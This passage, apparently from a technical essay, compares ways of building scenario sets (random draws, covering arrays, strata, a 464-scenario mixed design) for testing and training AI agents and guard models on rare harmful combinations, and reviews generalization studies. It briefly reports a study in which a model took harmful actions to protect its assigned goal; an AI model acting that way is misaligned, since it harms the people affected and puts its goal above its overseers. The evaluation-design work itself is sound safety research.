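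Most of those attempts come from waiting for the right cell to come up again. If the pipeline instead retries a cell whose draft failed, it needs an average of two attempts per cell at a 52% pass rate and 20 at a 5% pass rate. A developer who filters should record failed cells and retry them, at least when the severity is high.

As with the earlier set of 1,000 scenarios, strata help only if their boundaries separate the danger from more common cells. Dividing the scenarios equally among the ten harm types barely changes the odds, whereas reserving half the set for severity 5 more than doubles the chance of including the three-level and four-level dangers. Giving the four-level cell its own stratum guarantees that the set includes it, but the developer has to know which cell that is.

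### A mixed design of 464 scenarios

A developer who can't name the dangerous cells may still be able to say how bad an outcome would be. In that case one option is to write a scenario for each of the 400 cells at severity 5 and use the 80-row array for the rest. Sixteen rows of the array already have severity 5, so the total is

400 + 80 − 16 = 464 scenarios

This set contains every pair of levels and every cell at the highest severity, including all three planted dangers. The table below compares it with sets of similar size. The right-hand column is for a danger that occurs only with a particular harm type, a particular risk source and one of the lower severities.

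| Set | Scenarios | Four-level danger at severity 5 | Four-level danger at severity 1–4 | Three-level danger at severity 1–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draws | 464 | 21% | 21% | 69% |
| Array of strength 3 | 400 | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| Mixed design | 464 | 100% | 4% | 20% |

The mixed design gives up much of the coverage at lower severities to guarantee the worst cases. This is sensible only if the developer can recognise the worst cases beforehand. An agent that renumbers pages may look harmless, for example, but could delete a year of lecture notes. If the developer rates a catastrophic danger as severity 3, its chance of inclusion falls from 100% to 4%. If this happens to one catastrophic danger in five, the set includes about 81% of all catastrophic dangers. Extending the full block to severity 4 protects against ratings that are one level too low, but raises the total to 848 scenarios.

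The design also assumes that all 400 severe cells are coherent. If severity 5 means permanent harm, the 80 cells with reversibility 1 must be removed. The array's four contradictory rows then need the repair described earlier, which leaves two at severity 5 and moves the other two to severity 1. The total becomes 386.

A developer who wants only the two guarantees could use 440 scenarios on the full grid. The severe block contains every pair of harm type and risk source, and 40 more scenarios cover the remaining pairs. The other 24 scenarios in the larger design are useful because they raise the number of pairs of harm type and risk source that have a milder example from at most 40 to 64. Without milder examples, a guard model might learn to treat every false reading near a patient as a catastrophe.

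### The methods side by side

| Method | Guarantee | Cost on the example grid | Incoherent cells | Typical way of losing a rare dangerous cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent draws and a filter | None for any particular cell | About 31,500 drafts to fill every cell, if all have a 52% acceptance rate | Rejected after writing | The filter rejects most of its drafts |
| Deriving or merging axes | No contradictions between the axes involved | 400 cells if severity and reversibility merge | Absent by definition | Different harms share one level |
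| Pruning pair by pair | No forbidden pair appears | 285 judgements, plus the scenarios | Deleted before writing | One wrong judgement deletes 25 to 80 cells |
| Quotas for strata | A minimum number per stratum | At least one scenario per stratum | Need a separate check | Common cells use up the stratum's quota |
| Covering array | Every pair, or every triple | 80 or 400 scenarios | Leave gaps when a reviewer rejects their rows | The danger needs more levels than the array's strength |
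| Array with rules and seeds | Every permitted pair and every named row | 80 scenarios or slightly more | Excluded during construction | Nobody names the danger, or a wrong rule blocks it |
| Search directed at failures | None for failures not yet found | Probably many runs per filled cell | Need a separate check | The search keeps returning to familiar failures |
| Building from tools and objects | Scenarios start from what is available | No fixed number | Causally impossible ones mostly don't arise | The chosen environment lacks the necessary tool |
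| Mixed design | Every pair and every cell at severity 5 | 464 scenarios | Need rules or a filter | The danger gets too low a severity rating |

All of these methods depend on which levels, tools and settings the developer thought to include, and with any of them someone still has to read the finished scenarios.

The methods differ mainly in when someone judges a combination. Pruning and array rules require that judgment before any scenario exists, which saves work, but one mistake removes many cells and leaves no failed draft to inspect. A filter judges one draft at a time, so the developer can notice a cell that keeps failing and try again. A developer who builds scenarios from tools mostly doesn't have to ask whether a combination is causally possible until they look at the empty cells.

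The methods also differ in which combinations they prioritise. A covering array gives trivial and fatal pairs the same priority. *AgentDoG 1.5* keeps rare combinations regardless of severity, as long as the trajectory clearly supports the labels. Directed search favours situations where the current agent fails, so its results can go out of date when the agent changes. The mixed design is the only method in the table that uses severity to decide how many combinations to cover, although a developer could also use severity to set quotas or choose seeds.

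### Testing: when one scenario per cell is enough

For a test, one scenario can be enough to reveal a weakness, but on any given run the agent might not reach the dangerous decision, or might reach it and not fail.

*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) tested a model that could protect its assigned goal only by doing something harmful. The paper separated runs in which the model refused from runs in which it never resolved the conflict. In multi-step simulated environments, low rates of harmful action came mostly from unresolved runs. The rate fell further when the model had to discover the conflict through tools. A safe result in one cell may therefore mean only that the agent never resolved the conflict.

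Chance can also hide a failure. *Genetic Algorithms for Redundancy in Interaction Testing* (2020) handles noisy systems by building arrays in which every combination appears several times. The mixed design takes 4,176 runs if each scenario is run nine times, the number calculated earlier for a failure rate of 30%. This is much less work than writing 4,176 scenarios, but repeating the same story can't show whether the failure depends on its wording.

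Testers may be able to estimate some cells without running them. Arif and colleagues note that earlier work on deep learning used covering arrays to vary the tests, without modelling how combinations affect behaviour. Jaipersaud and Creager modelled those effects for conflicts between goals and harms. They first had the model compare goals with goals and harms with harms, to score each goal for importance and each harm for severity. Adding the effects of importance and severity explained more than half of the variation in the model's choices on combinations held back from the fit.

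Adding a fictional setting made the model more inclined to refuse but largely preserved the order of the conflicts from least to most risky, which is encouraging for ranking cells. A developer could rank the severe cells with short prompts, then use most of the full simulated runs on those near the top. However, the result comes from one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and much of the variation remained unexplained. Some of that variation could come from a danger that appears only when four particular levels combine, because an additive model has no term for such a combination.

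### Training: what a model learns about unseen cells

A training set doesn't need an example of every cell if the model can apply what it learns to combinations it hasn't seen. The most favourable evidence comes from a simulated robot. In *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had the robot put one of four objects into one of four containers and then press one of four buttons, which makes 64 possible tasks. They trained it on 16 tasks that included every pair of instructions exactly once. It succeeded in 78.2% of trials on the other 48, almost the same as the 78.6% it achieved across all 64 after training on all of them.

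Covering each level only once was much less effective. Four tasks can include every object, container and button, but a robot trained on those four failed almost every new combination. One additional demonstration of each of the 64 tasks raised its success on them from 0.4% to 54.7%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the robot had already learned the movements but couldn't connect them to unfamiliar instructions. A guard model trained on the three-scenario grid described earlier might have a similar problem with the six empty cells.

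Coverage mattered even more when one instruction affected how to carry out another. In another task, the robot had to put two objects into different containers, so the right place for the first object depended on where the second would go. Wang and colleagues kept the number of training tasks the same but reduced how many of the relevant pairs appeared. Success on the training tasks rose, but success on new combinations fell, and the robot put both objects into the same container more often. A developer who measures accuracy only on covered cells could therefore see accuracy improve while the model gets worse on the missing ones.

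The robot experiment doesn't settle whether 80 scenarios are enough for the example grid. Both training sets contain every pair, but Wang and colleagues' 16 tasks were a quarter of all possible combinations, while the 80-row array contains only 4% of the grid's cells. Wang and colleagues also say that longer tasks may require coverage of combinations larger than pairs.

In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) found that the share of combinations image models see in training affects how well they handle the rest. They trained models to recognise two properties at once, such as colour and shape, while withholding some combinations. Models that had seen less than about 10% of the combinations performed at chance on the others. Accuracy on unseen combinations was 60–80% for models that had seen between 25% and 75%, and above 75% it exceeded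 90% on most datasets. Training on four times as many images of the same combinations still left a large gap in accuracy between seen and unseen ones.

With only two properties, every combination is also a pair, so the experiment can't show whether a model needs a large share of pairs or of whole cells. The 80-row array covers every pair, but if whole cells matter, its 4% coverage is in the range where the image models failed. Uselis and colleagues also prove that two combinations per value can be enough, but only if the model represents a combination as the sum of its parts. The pretrained models they tested did this only partly. These models did better on unseen combinations than models trained from scratch, and still improved as they saw more combinations.

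Low error on the training cells doesn't show that a model has learned to combine the parts correctly. *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) points out that solutions that do this and solutions that don't can both fit the training data. The probability of reaching a correct solution drops sharply as the number of unseen combinations grows. The 80-row array leaves 1,920 cells unseen, and the mixed design leaves 1,536.

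Safe behaviour may also transfer less well than ordinary skill. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, trained small agents to imitate either a teacher that followed safety requirements or one that ignored them. Their language-model agent handled customer records. The table shows how far its actions differed from the teacher's:

| Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
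|---|---|---|
| Ignored safety | 15.8 | 16.9 |
| Followed safety requirements | 16.5 | 25.9 |

The two teachers were about equally easy to imitate on familiar tasks, but only the safe one became much harder to imitate on new tasks. Slutzky and colleagues found the same pattern with a simulated drone. They explain it mathematically for a simple control problem, where the best safe behaviour can change much more abruptly from one task to the next than the best behaviour without safety requirements. For example, a record-keeping agent can create any new account in much the same way, but whether it should stop and warn the user depends on the details.

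This makes it doubtful that the robots' 78% would carry over to agent safety. But the language model had only a billion parameters, and the study held out tasks rather than combinations of risk labels. Safe behaviour may transfer better with larger models or other training methods.

The number of examples per cell matters too. When the total number of demonstrations was small, Wang and colleagues' robot did better with more examples of the 16 selected tasks than with fewer examples of all 64. The difference shrank as the total grew. A developer with 2,000 training scenarios has a similar choice between one scenario for every cell and 25 for each row of the 80-row array. One scenario per cell gives a model little chance to separate the risk from incidental details, such as the name of the hospital. But if the developer writes 25 per row, the model has to generalise to the 96% of cells that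 have no training scenarios.

As a compromise, the mixed design could use the 2,000 scenarios to provide four examples for each of the 400 severe cells and about six for each of the 64 milder cells it includes. The model would then have direct examples of the worst combinations and would have to generalise mainly where mistakes do less harm. To find out how well it generalises, the developer can leave 40 of the severe cells out of a trial training run and test the model on them. If it does much worse on those 40 than on the other 360, it probably also does badly on many of the milder cells that the design leaves out.
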